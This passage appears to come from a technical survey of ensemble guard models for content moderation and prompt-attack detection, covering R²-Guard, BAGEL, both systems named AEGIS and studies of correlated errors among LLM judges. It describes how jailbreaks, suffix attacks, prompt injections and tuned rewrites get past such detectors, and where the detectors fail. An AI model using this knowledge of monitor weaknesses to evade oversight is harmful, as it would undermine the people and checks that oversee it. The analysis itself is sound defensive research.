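R²-Guard did very well against added suffixes, which leave the original request in place, but lost most of its advantage against full rewrites. Kang and Li suggest that some rewrites had become less harmful, for example by changing "grab the gun" to "grab the water gun", but they do not report how many. They also report attack success rates of only about 15% and 17% for two competing models against PAIR, which contradicts their statement that R²-Guard was much more robust than the others. These two figures exactly match those models' averages over the other attacks, so they may be a copying error.

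A more serious problem is that AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so the test could not measure false positives. R²-Guard's rules push scores upwards, so some of its apparent robustness may come from flagging more prompts of every kind at a threshold of 0.5. The results on the six datasets are better evidence that the rules help, because those datasets include harmless texts and the measure covers all thresholds. However, the texts in those datasets were not altered to fool R²-Guard.

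### Rules that correct a main classifier

Li also worked on an earlier system with a more developed theory. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gürel, Qi and colleagues used rules to correct a road sign classifier. The main classifier decides, for example, whether an image shows a stop sign. Auxiliary models detect simpler features, and two kinds of rule connect those features to the answer.

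- A permissive rule covers a feature that is sufficient for the answer. If the feature is present, the image shows a stop sign.
- A preventative rule covers a feature that is necessary for it. Every stop sign is an octagon, so an image without an octagon does not show one.

Each auxiliary model can therefore vote in only one direction. A permissive model adds its weight to "stop sign" only when it finds its feature, and a preventative model adds its weight to "not a stop sign" only when its feature is missing. The main classifier always adds its weight to the class it predicts.

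Suppose an attacker has put stickers on a speed-limit sign, and the main classifier, with a weight of 2, mistakes it for a stop sign. One preventative model looks for an octagon and another for the word "STOP". Each has a weight of 1.5, and neither finds its feature. The weights total 2 for a stop sign and 3 against. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a stop sign is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 2)), or about 0.27, so the system corrects the mistake.

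Gürel and colleagues proved that adding such models can make the system more accurate on a mixture of normal and attacked images. Their proof assumes the models make independent errors once the true answer and the type of image (normal or attacked) are fixed. The result depends on the auxiliary models' truth rate, α, which is how often a model votes when it should, and their false rate, ε, which is how often it votes when it should not.

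In the simplest case, there are *n* permissive and *n* preventative models with the same α and ε, and the two answers are equally common. The main classifier is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. If α is greater than ε, then

accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−2*n*(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, accuracy is at least 92% with five models of each kind and at least 99% with ten. Weaker models can also work, but only in much larger numbers. With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, accuracy is guaranteed to be only at least 55% with ten of each kind, but at least 98% with fifty.

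Another theorem gives a condition under which the whole system is certain to beat the main classifier. Suppose half the images are attacked and the main classifier is again right on all the normal ones and none of the attacked ones. Then α must exceed ε by about 0.60 with ten auxiliary models of each kind, but only by 0.25 with fifty. The system may still beat the main classifier when this condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

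The experiments used images of twelve types of German road sign, with American stop signs in some tests. Stickers and similar physical alterations to stop signs reduced the main classifier's accuracy from 100% to 5%. With the auxiliary models and rules, accuracy was 87.5% on the altered signs and stayed at 100% on normal images. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of only about 40 images. The attacker in this test had full access to the main classifier but did not target the auxiliary models directly. In other tests, Gürel and colleagues built attacks using an imitation of the whole system.

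How well these results apply to text is uncertain. The law fixes a stop sign's shape, but few kinds of harmful text have a feature as definite and easy to check. One might write the rule "a threat must have a target", but detecting the target of a veiled threat can be as hard as detecting the threat. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for moderation models, since Jian and colleagues found that rewrites tuned against one model often fooled another. R²-Guard's rules mostly make category scores consistent with each other. They don't supply new evidence the way a separate octagon detector does.

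### Weighting specialists by their record

Written rules stay the same until someone edits them. An ensemble can instead adjust the weight given to each specialist as evidence about that specialist's accuracy comes in. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for language-model moderation, an NVIDIA system of the same name built from several fine-tuned guard models.

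The best guard model depended on the test dataset. On NVIDIA's own dataset, a model based on the 43-billion-parameter NeMo had the highest F1, at 0.89, while a permissive version of Llama Guard scored 0.76. On OpenAI's dataset, the permissive Llama Guard scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.71. The two datasets follow different safety policies, so an operator may not know in advance which model will suit a new policy.

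AEGIS uses a standard method called exponential weighting. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the system repeats the following steps for each text.

1. Collect a verdict from every expert.
2. Choose one expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and use its verdict.
3. Get feedback on what the right answer was.
4. Update the weight of every expert: *w* ← *w* · exp(−η*l*).

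Here *l* is the expert's loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The learning rate, η, sets how quickly the weights fall. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.05, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 5%.

Suppose three experts have been wrong 10, 20 and 40 times in 100 texts.

| Mistakes in 100 texts | Weight | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|
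| 10 | e^(−0.5) = 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 20 | e^(−1) = 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 40 | e^(−2) = 0.14 | 0.12 |

At this point, the system still uses one of the weaker experts for nearly half the texts. If the experts' error rates stay the same, it has about a 17% chance of being wrong on the next text, compared with 10% for the best expert. After 500 texts at the same rates, it has about a 92% chance of choosing the best expert.

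Regret is how many more mistakes the system makes than the expert that turns out to be best. With *K* experts and *T* texts, the expected regret grows no faster than √(*T* log *K*), even if the texts arrive in the worst possible order. A hundredfold increase in texts raises this bound only tenfold, so the average regret per text shrinks towards zero. The bound requires a learning rate, η, that suits the number of texts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a version in which η gradually falls, but their main version used a fixed value.

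Low regret guarantees only that AEGIS will do almost as well as its best expert, which may still make many mistakes. If every expert misses a new jailbreak, AEGIS misses it too, and its regret does not increase. Because AEGIS follows one expert at a time, it also cannot use the others to outvote that expert when it is wrong, as a majority vote can.

AEGIS can also be slow to react. Suppose that after 1,000 texts one expert has made 100 mistakes and another 200. If a new attack then fools the first expert every time and the second never, the first must make 100 more mistakes before the two have equal weights. Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce this delay with a version that perturbs the weights, so that the system switches experts more readily. They also suggested that random selection would make AEGIS harder to attack, but didn't test this.

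The greatest practical difficulty is that updating the weights requires a correct answer for each text, and a system with a reliable source of correct answers would hardly need the experts. In the test of the weighting method, GPT-4 judged texts from OpenAI's dataset, so any mistakes it made could have affected the weights. For real use, Ghosh and colleagues propose a short adaptation phase, in which a human compliance team gives feedback, followed by a much longer phase in which the system uses only the best expert and is therefore a single classifier.

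The jailbreak tests covered individual experts and the models they were built from, but not the weighted ensemble, so they measure the effect of fine-tuning and not of weighting. Each model was tested with 30 prompts from TAP and with 20 adversarial suffixes added to ten toxic queries. No suffix succeeded against any model. For TAP, fine-tuning reportedly reduced the attack success rate from 66.67% to 33.33% for Llama Guard and from 88.88% to 0% for NeMo. The denominator is unclear, because no whole number of prompts out of 30 gives 88.88%.

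### BAGEL's specialists

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, an ensemble that detects malicious prompts and needs no feedback while it is running. It uses nine small specialist models, each a copy of Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 fine-tuned on a different dataset. Some datasets contain mainly jailbreaks, and others contain openly harmful requests or prompt injections, which hide a malicious instruction inside an innocent task.

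BAGEL is named after bagging, which trains each model on a sample of the same dataset, but BAGEL trains each specialist on a separate dataset. Developers can therefore add a specialist for a new attack without retraining the others. The datasets range from about 1,000 to 253,000 examples.

For each prompt, BAGEL picks a random subset of the specialists and averages their scores. The scores need adjusting first, because the specialists differ in calibration. Hassan and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset and used it to find the threshold, τ, that gave that specialist the best F1. They then shifted its scores so that this threshold fell at 0.5:

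adjusted score = original score − τ + 0.5

Suppose one specialist has a threshold of 0.8 and gives a prompt 0.70, while another has a threshold of 0.4 and gives it 0.45. The plain average is 0.575, which is high enough to flag the prompt. The adjusted scores are 0.40 and 0.55, which average 0.475, so the prompt passes.

The adjustment aligns the thresholds but does not give the specialists equal influence. A specialist with a threshold of 0.9 has a maximum adjusted score of 0.6, only slightly above the cut-off, while one with a threshold of 0.1 can reach 1.4 and outweigh several others. The thresholds may also be wrong for new kinds of prompt, since each comes from the same dataset as its specialist's training examples.

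BAGEL can also use a router, a 66-million-parameter model called DistilBERT. The router learns to predict which of the nine datasets a prompt most resembles, and the specialist trained on that dataset takes one of the places in the subset. BAGEL still fills the other places at random, which gives the ensemble some protection if the router chooses badly. Because the router is trained to match prompts to datasets, the specialist it picks may not be the one that would classify the prompt best.

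Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL on 5,340 prompts from five datasets that they had not used for training or calibration. The table gives F1 scores.

| Specialists per prompt | Random selection | With router |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| 9 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

Most of the benefit of adding specialists came from the first five. The router helped most when few specialists examined each prompt, because a single random pick has only a one-in-nine chance of selecting any particular specialist. When all nine are used, the router has nothing to choose. Three specialists with the router did slightly better than all nine without it, which suggests that extra specialists can reduce a suitable one's influence on the result.

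### Why flagging everything would score 0.886

A detector that flagged every prompt would have a higher F1 score than any version of BAGEL, although it would be useless in practice. Of the 5,340 test prompts, 4,243 were malicious and 1,097 were harmless, so its recall would be 100% and its precision would be 4,243 ÷ 5,340, or 79.5%. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.795 × 1 ÷ 1.795 = 0.886.

The table compares BAGEL with other systems on the same prompts. The attack success rates are out of all 4,243 malicious prompts, and the false positive rates are out of all 1,097 harmless ones.

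| System | Attack success rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | F1 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five random specialists | 34.2 | 30.7 | 0.757 | 67.5 |
| BAGEL, three specialists with router | 32.5 | 28.8 | 0.772 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters (Google) | 43.1 | 6.8 | 0.717 | 75.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 52.8 | 8.9 | 0.631 | 69.2 |
| StruQ | 6.5 | 73.2 | 0.880 | 60.2 |
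| Flagging everything | 0 | 100 | 0.886 | 50.0 |

StruQ has the highest F1 of the real systems because it flags nearly everything. It was designed to make a language model ignore injected instructions, and Hassan and colleagues adapted it into a detector.

ShieldGemma has the highest balanced accuracy, which weights malicious and harmless prompts equally. It missed about 450 more malicious prompts than BAGEL with the router, but wrongly flagged about 240 fewer harmless ones. The second difference is proportionally much larger because there were only about a quarter as many harmless prompts as malicious ones. Fewer false flags raise F1 only slightly when most of the test prompts are malicious.

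The difference would matter more in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, BAGEL with the router would catch about 68 of them and raise about 2,850 false alarms, while ShieldGemma would catch 57 and raise about 670. BAGEL would probably raise fewer false alarms than this, because at least 19% of the harmless test prompts were deliberately phrased like jailbreaks. An operator could also raise its thresholds. But Hassan and colleagues did not compare the systems at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear which is better at separating malicious prompts from harmless ones.

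### Adding a specialist for a new attack

To find out whether BAGEL could adapt, Hassan and colleagues trained a tenth specialist on WildJailbreak, a dataset that hadn't been used to train the others. They retrained the router to include it and then tested the system on 2,210 separate WildJailbreak prompts. When the router chose a single specialist for each prompt, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The gain was smaller when the system also used randomly chosen specialists, because most of them had not been trained on this kind of jailbreak.

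This is a large improvement from training one small model, but 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts were malicious, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 score of 0.95. It's unclear from that score alone how much of the gain came from better recognition and how much from flagging more prompts. The new specialist was also trained on examples from the same source as the test. The experiment therefore shows how BAGEL might respond to an attack once developers have collected examples of it, but doesn't test how it would handle an attack nobody had seen before.

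BAGEL had more trouble with conversations in which the harmful request emerges over several messages. On a nearly balanced set of 2,400 conversations, all nine specialists together reached an F1 of 0.704, but they flagged 50.8% of the harmless conversations. Five random specialists scored 0.660, roughly what flagging everything would achieve. Part of the problem is that Prompt Guard can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the system cut off longer conversations. Scoring each message separately avoided this limit, but then any message in a harmless conversation could trigger a false alarm. With five specialists, the false positive rate rose from 74.8% to 89.4%.

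### Several specialists or one shared model?

BAGEL's specialists were much better at catching attacks than the original Prompt Guard, but they had also been trained on far more examples. Hassan and colleagues did not fine-tune a single Prompt Guard on all nine datasets, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from using specialists and how much came from the extra training data.

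*JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a moderation system for a bank's chatbot. The system, JurEE, is built from DeBERTa, a family of small language models designed for analysing text. It sorts messages into ordinary banking questions and five other categories: harmful, off-topic, attacks on the system, complaints, and messages from vulnerable customers. In its main version, the categories share part of one model but have separate outputs.

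On 2,175 test messages, JurEE had an F1 of 0.92. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 and GPT-4o scored 0.59 when Nasrabadi gave them the list of categories and asked them to choose one. GPT-3.5 improved to 0.61 when it judged each category in a separate request. The comparison favored JurEE, which had trained on about 41,000 examples from the same sources as the test messages, while the GPT models had only a description of the categories. Adding two examples per category raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.54 to 0.67.

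Nasrabadi also trained six separate small models, one for each category. Together they scored 0.89, while one small model covering all six categories scored 0.88. A medium-sized model covering all six scored 0.91, with less than a quarter of the six small models' combined parameters. Splitting the work among specialists therefore added at most about 0.01, so JurEE's advantage over the GPT models came mainly from training on the bank's own categories and data.

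## When do several models cancel one another's errors?

Several models cancel one another's errors when they go wrong on different texts. If one detector misses an insult and two others catch it, a majority vote catches it too, but the vote can't correct an error that all three make. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how accurate its members are and how often they make the same mistakes.

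### Votes and the jury theorem

The classical argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and jurors' errors are independent, meaning that one juror's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Then the chance that a majority vote is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%.

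If three detectors each miss 10% of harmful texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8% of those texts. The vote misses a text when at least two detectors miss it. All three miss with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two miss with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, for a total of 0.028.

Now suppose that on 40% of texts, the three detectors always either all catch the text or all miss it. Each detector still misses 10% of texts by itself. The vote misses 10% of those texts and 2.8% of the rest, for a total of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2.8% = 5.7%. The table extends the example to larger ensembles.

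| Detectors | Missed if independent (%) | Missed if 40% of texts share one outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.0 |

Adding detectors to an ensemble soon removes nearly all the errors that its members make separately, but the ensemble still misses the 4% of texts that every detector misses.

The theorem also implies that if each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a new kind of scam appears and each detector catches only 40% of the examples. Three independent detectors catch 35% by majority vote, and nine catch 27%. Voting can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary texts but reduce it on texts that most detectors are likely to misclassify.

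### Averages, correlation and shared bias

Averaging scores has the same limit. Suppose each model's score differs from the right value by a bias *b*, which all the models share, plus an error that varies from text to text. The varying errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The expected squared error of an average of *k* models is

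*b*² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *k*

Only the last term shrinks as the number of models grows. If the models score harmful texts 0.2 too low on average, σ² is 0.09 and ρ is 0.4, the expected squared error is 0.130 for one model, 0.094 for three and 0.082 for nine, and it never falls below 0.076 however many are added.

An operator can often correct the shared bias *b* by lowering the threshold. The middle term is harder to correct because it comes from particular texts that the models misjudge together.

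The formula also gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent models whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated ones. An average of *n* independent models has variance σ² ÷ *n*. Setting this equal to the last two terms above gives

*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In the example with shared outcomes, the correlation between any two detectors' errors is exactly 0.4. Three detectors count as 1.67 effective votes, and nine count as 2.14. Adding more detectors cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

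A second result shows what disagreement contributes. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used the word "ambiguity" for the variation among the members' outputs. For squared error and a plain average,

ensemble's error = members' mean error − ambiguity

where the ambiguity is the mean squared distance of the members' scores from their average. In the table, both texts are harmful, so the right score is 1.

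| Text | Members' scores | Average score | Members' mean squared error | Ambiguity | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Polite scam | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.647 | 0.007 | 0.640 |

Averaging the models' predictions removes more than a quarter of their mean error on the insult, because the predictions differ, but almost none on the scam, because the predictions are similar and all wrong.

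Ambiguity can't be negative, so the squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the mean squared error of the members. It can easily be larger than the best member's, as with the insult, where the first model's squared error is 0.01 and the ensemble's is 0.16. The guarantee doesn't extend to majority votes. In the example of the new scam, each detector misses 60% and the vote of three misses 65%.

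An operator can measure ambiguity without labels because it depends only on the models' scores. But ambiguity can be low whether the models are all correct or all wrong.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families to see how strongly the errors of real language models correlate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer.

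On MNLI, the main dataset, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The nine judges therefore supplied the equivalent of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone supplied about 1.96, and an unlimited number of similar judges would supply fewer than 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been with independent judges, using a simulation in which each judge voted separately, with its own observed error rates for each answer and level of difficulty. The table includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

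| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy, majority vote (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best judge's accuracy (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Panel's predicted accuracy if independent (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The panel did no better than the best judge on MNLI and clearly worse on the other three. Agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness than the panel's size suggests. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, whereas almost none would have been if the judges were independent.

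Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers made almost no difference.

Some of the apparent shared error probably comes from items whose official answer is disputed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of these, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the official answer. Kohli's simulation allows for difficulty by sorting items by how much people disagreed, which is only a rough guide to what a language model finds hard.

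A comparison with human panels helps separate the two causes. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the annotations, and the panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The simulated people shared no blind spots, so the panels fell short of ten votes only because some items were more disputed than others. The models' much lower count suggests that they also share blind spots. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes.

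### Can a better combination rule close the gap?

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. The first, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, without labels. The second weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items, and the third chooses weights to offset the correlations between judges. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Combination rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
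|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. Correlation weighting closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

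Kohli's results show that the rules tested did not help much, but they don't establish Kohli's broader conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from these judges. Accuracy weighting barely differs from a majority vote when the judges are similarly accurate, and on MNLI the weights would range only from about 0.64 to 0.72. Kohli did not test a trained meta-learner, which could give nearly all the weight to one judge, as Ting and Witten's did on their vowel data. On SNLI, following the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap.

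Using only the best judge requires knowing which one it is, and that varied by dataset. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, Claude's accuracy was 68.3%, almost four points below the panel's. An operator with few labelled texts or changing traffic may reasonably prefer a panel, because it is never the worst choice and a single judge might be.

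### Does the result hold for harmful content?

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the inference tests with 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The larger panel still had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

They then had another panel of 32 models judge whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic. The effective number of votes was 1.68, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58. About 57% of the variation in the models' errors was common to the panel, so averaging could not remove it. By another measure, the panel's votes reflected the split of human opinion about as well as 1.5 randomly chosen annotators would.

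Errors are therefore correlated in moderation too, at least among general-purpose language models, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary posts. Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so their sample contains far more borderline cases than an ordinary stream of posts. Correlation would probably be lower with more clear-cut cases, although Kohli's results for undisputed items suggest it would still be substantial.

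There are other reasons not to apply the figure of about two votes to every moderation ensemble. The judges in both studies were general-purpose models answering the same question about the same text. An ensemble could instead combine a character-based filter, a model trained on one platform's past decisions and a check of the sender's account history, which may fail on different texts. Both studies also count a miss and a false alarm as equally serious, and neither altered any text to fool the judges. Jian and colleagues found that rewrites tuned against one moderator often fool another, which suggests that errors on altered texts overlap heavily too.

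The individually strongest judges do not necessarily make the most accurate ensemble. Li and colleagues formed every possible panel of five and of seven judges on each of four datasets, and in all eight cases some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of individually strongest judges. On the toxic comments, the five strongest judges reached 68.5% by majority vote, and replacing at most two of them could raise this to 69.9%.

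To gain the most diversity without losing accuracy, Li and colleagues replaced judges that individually ranked first to sixth with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges they removed mostly gave the same verdicts as one another. This agrees with SIREN, where the second-best classifier usually made a stack worse. But Li and colleagues selected and tested the panels on the same items, so the reported gains of 0.7 to 2.7 points from choosing for accuracy are probably overestimates.

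### Why an earlier study favoured panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They used language models to grade other language models' answers across three settings and six datasets. A panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards answers from its members' own model families.

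Much of the conflict comes from different choices of comparison. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a large model such as GPT-4, the usual choice at the time, while Kohli compared the panel with whichever of its members turned out to be best.

Kohli's data on MNLI would support either conclusion.

| Comparison on MNLI | Accuracy (%) | Panel's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6 | 7.4 |
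| Average of the nine judges | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| Best judge, Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 0.2 |

Switching from GPT-4o to the panel would improve results substantially, but switching from Qwen3-32B, the best single judge, would gain almost nothing. The ambiguity decomposition predicts this pattern, because averaging beats the typical member whenever the members disagree but does not necessarily beat the best one.

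The choice of comparison is only part of the explanation. Verga and colleagues' judges assessed free-form answers, whereas Kohli's chose from a short list of labels, and how strongly the judges' errors correlate may depend on the task. Three cheap models may also be worth using for the cost saving alone, even if they only match an expensive one. For moderation, the fair comparison is between the ensemble and the best single classifier the operator could have chosen using the same labelled texts.

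### Do models from different families make different mistakes?

The errors of models from different companies may be less independent than operators often hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard's dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Many of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same few originals, such as Qwen 2.5, which probably raised the agreement.

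The 60% figure has no direct counterpart in moderation. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but if the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful measure for an ensemble is how often its models are wrong on the same text.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. In an ensemble that flags a text if either of two detectors does, the equivalent error is a harmful text that both detectors miss.

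If the two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

joint error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula shows how diversity and accuracy trade off.

| Each detector's miss rate (%) | Correlation | Missed by both (%) |
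|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 3.3 |

Lowering the correlation between detectors' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 helps about as much as lowering each detector's miss rate from 10% to 8%. Choosing a more diverse detector may therefore bring no benefit if it is even slightly less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues found that lowering the correlation between models did little to reduce their joint errors. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, much as SIREN does. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint error rate rose slightly,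 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Two of the five families contained only one model, and these models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixed pairs did about one point better with the first type of probe and no better with the second. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the other probe in a pair disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes, so an operator who relied on disagreement to find errors would have missed the rest.

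Kohli's results support the same conclusion. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for mixed pairs, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all mixed. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average for seven-judge panels. These findings give little reason to think that SIREN's small gain came from mixing families. Company names are a poor guide to how much models overlap, so an operator has to measure the overlap on labelled texts.

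### Asking one model many times

An operator might instead run the same model several times on each text and take a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested a similar idea with estimation questions, such as how many of a certain object exist. Numerical answers suit this test because an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. The study collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from fifteen open models, using groups of up to 30 copies of one model.

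Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = overall bias + error specific to the question + random error of that answer

Averaging several of a model's answers to the same question reduces only the random part of its error. The other two parts are the same for every copy of the model, so neither an average nor a median removes them. In the typical model, the question-specific part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors, so thirty copies were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. Using thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if each model's answers to a question had been unbiased as well as independent.

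Letting the copies discuss their answers reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the question-specific error almost unchanged. A correction learned from labelled questions removed the overall bias, much as a better threshold would for a classifier, but it could not remove the question-specific error either.

An ensemble of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for ensembles made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixed ensembles did significantly better than an ensemble of copies of the most accurate model.

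The figures depend on the task and on settings that made the models' answers fairly consistent. Voting should help more when random error makes up a larger share of total error. This may be true of Gomez and colleagues' small toxicity classifiers, since retraining alone could change many of their classifications. Repeated runs of one fixed guard model probably have less random error, so they will usually miss the same content.

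### A government test on prompt attacks

The studies so far mostly cover related tasks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested ensembles on a real guardrail problem at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The 929 test prompts included 770 harmless ones from public-service chatbots, some chosen because they resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o had written and refined against those chatbots.

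Five language models acted as judges. Each gave a verdict with low, medium or high confidence, which Le and colleagues converted to a score from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack). The ensemble used a weighted average of the scores. The researchers searched for the weights and threshold with the best F1 on four-fifths of the prompts, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times.

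The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. No set of four did better. Other combinations lowered F1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.863 alone but 0.835 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

Le and colleagues stress that larger ensembles were more likely to get worse. They compared each ensemble with the best smaller combination of the same judges, a test that gets harder as the ensemble grows. The next table also compares each ensemble with its best single member, calculated from their results.

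| Judges combined | Combinations | Better than best single member | Better than best smaller combination | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.899 |

Larger ensembles beat their best single member more often than smaller ones did. Several judges often beat one, but adding a third and fourth to a well-chosen pair seldom helps.

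These differences are all small. The test had only 159 attacks, so the gain from the best pair amounts to about five prompts, and the best trio adds one or two more. Some of the declines may also come from fitting the weights to too few examples, since a search with enough data could give an unhelpful judge almost no weight. The test also used fixed attacks that were not tuned to fool the ensembles. GovTech's live service uses a single judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

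### Votes from the layers of one model

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that seems to avoid the limits described above. Its detector, AEGIS (unrelated to NVIDIA's system of the same name), looks for prompt injections in the web pages and emails that a language model reads. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and AEGIS computes a score from the internal activity at each of several layers. In one version, each of these layers votes, and AEGIS flags the text if there are enough votes to flag it.

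Suppose each layer raises a false alarm on at most a share β of harmless texts, *L* layers vote, and the system requires Γ votes. If the layers' errors are independent, then

false positive rate ≤ e^(−2*L*(Γ/*L* − β)²)

When the required share of votes is greater than β, the bound shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The mathematics is sound and resembles Gürel and colleagues' result for road signs. The table shows what this implies when each layer has a false positive rate of 10% and a majority must agree. The last column is for layers that are not independent and, as in the earlier example, all share one outcome on 40% of texts.

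| Layers | Votes needed | Bound (%) | Exact rate if independent (%) | Rate with shared outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
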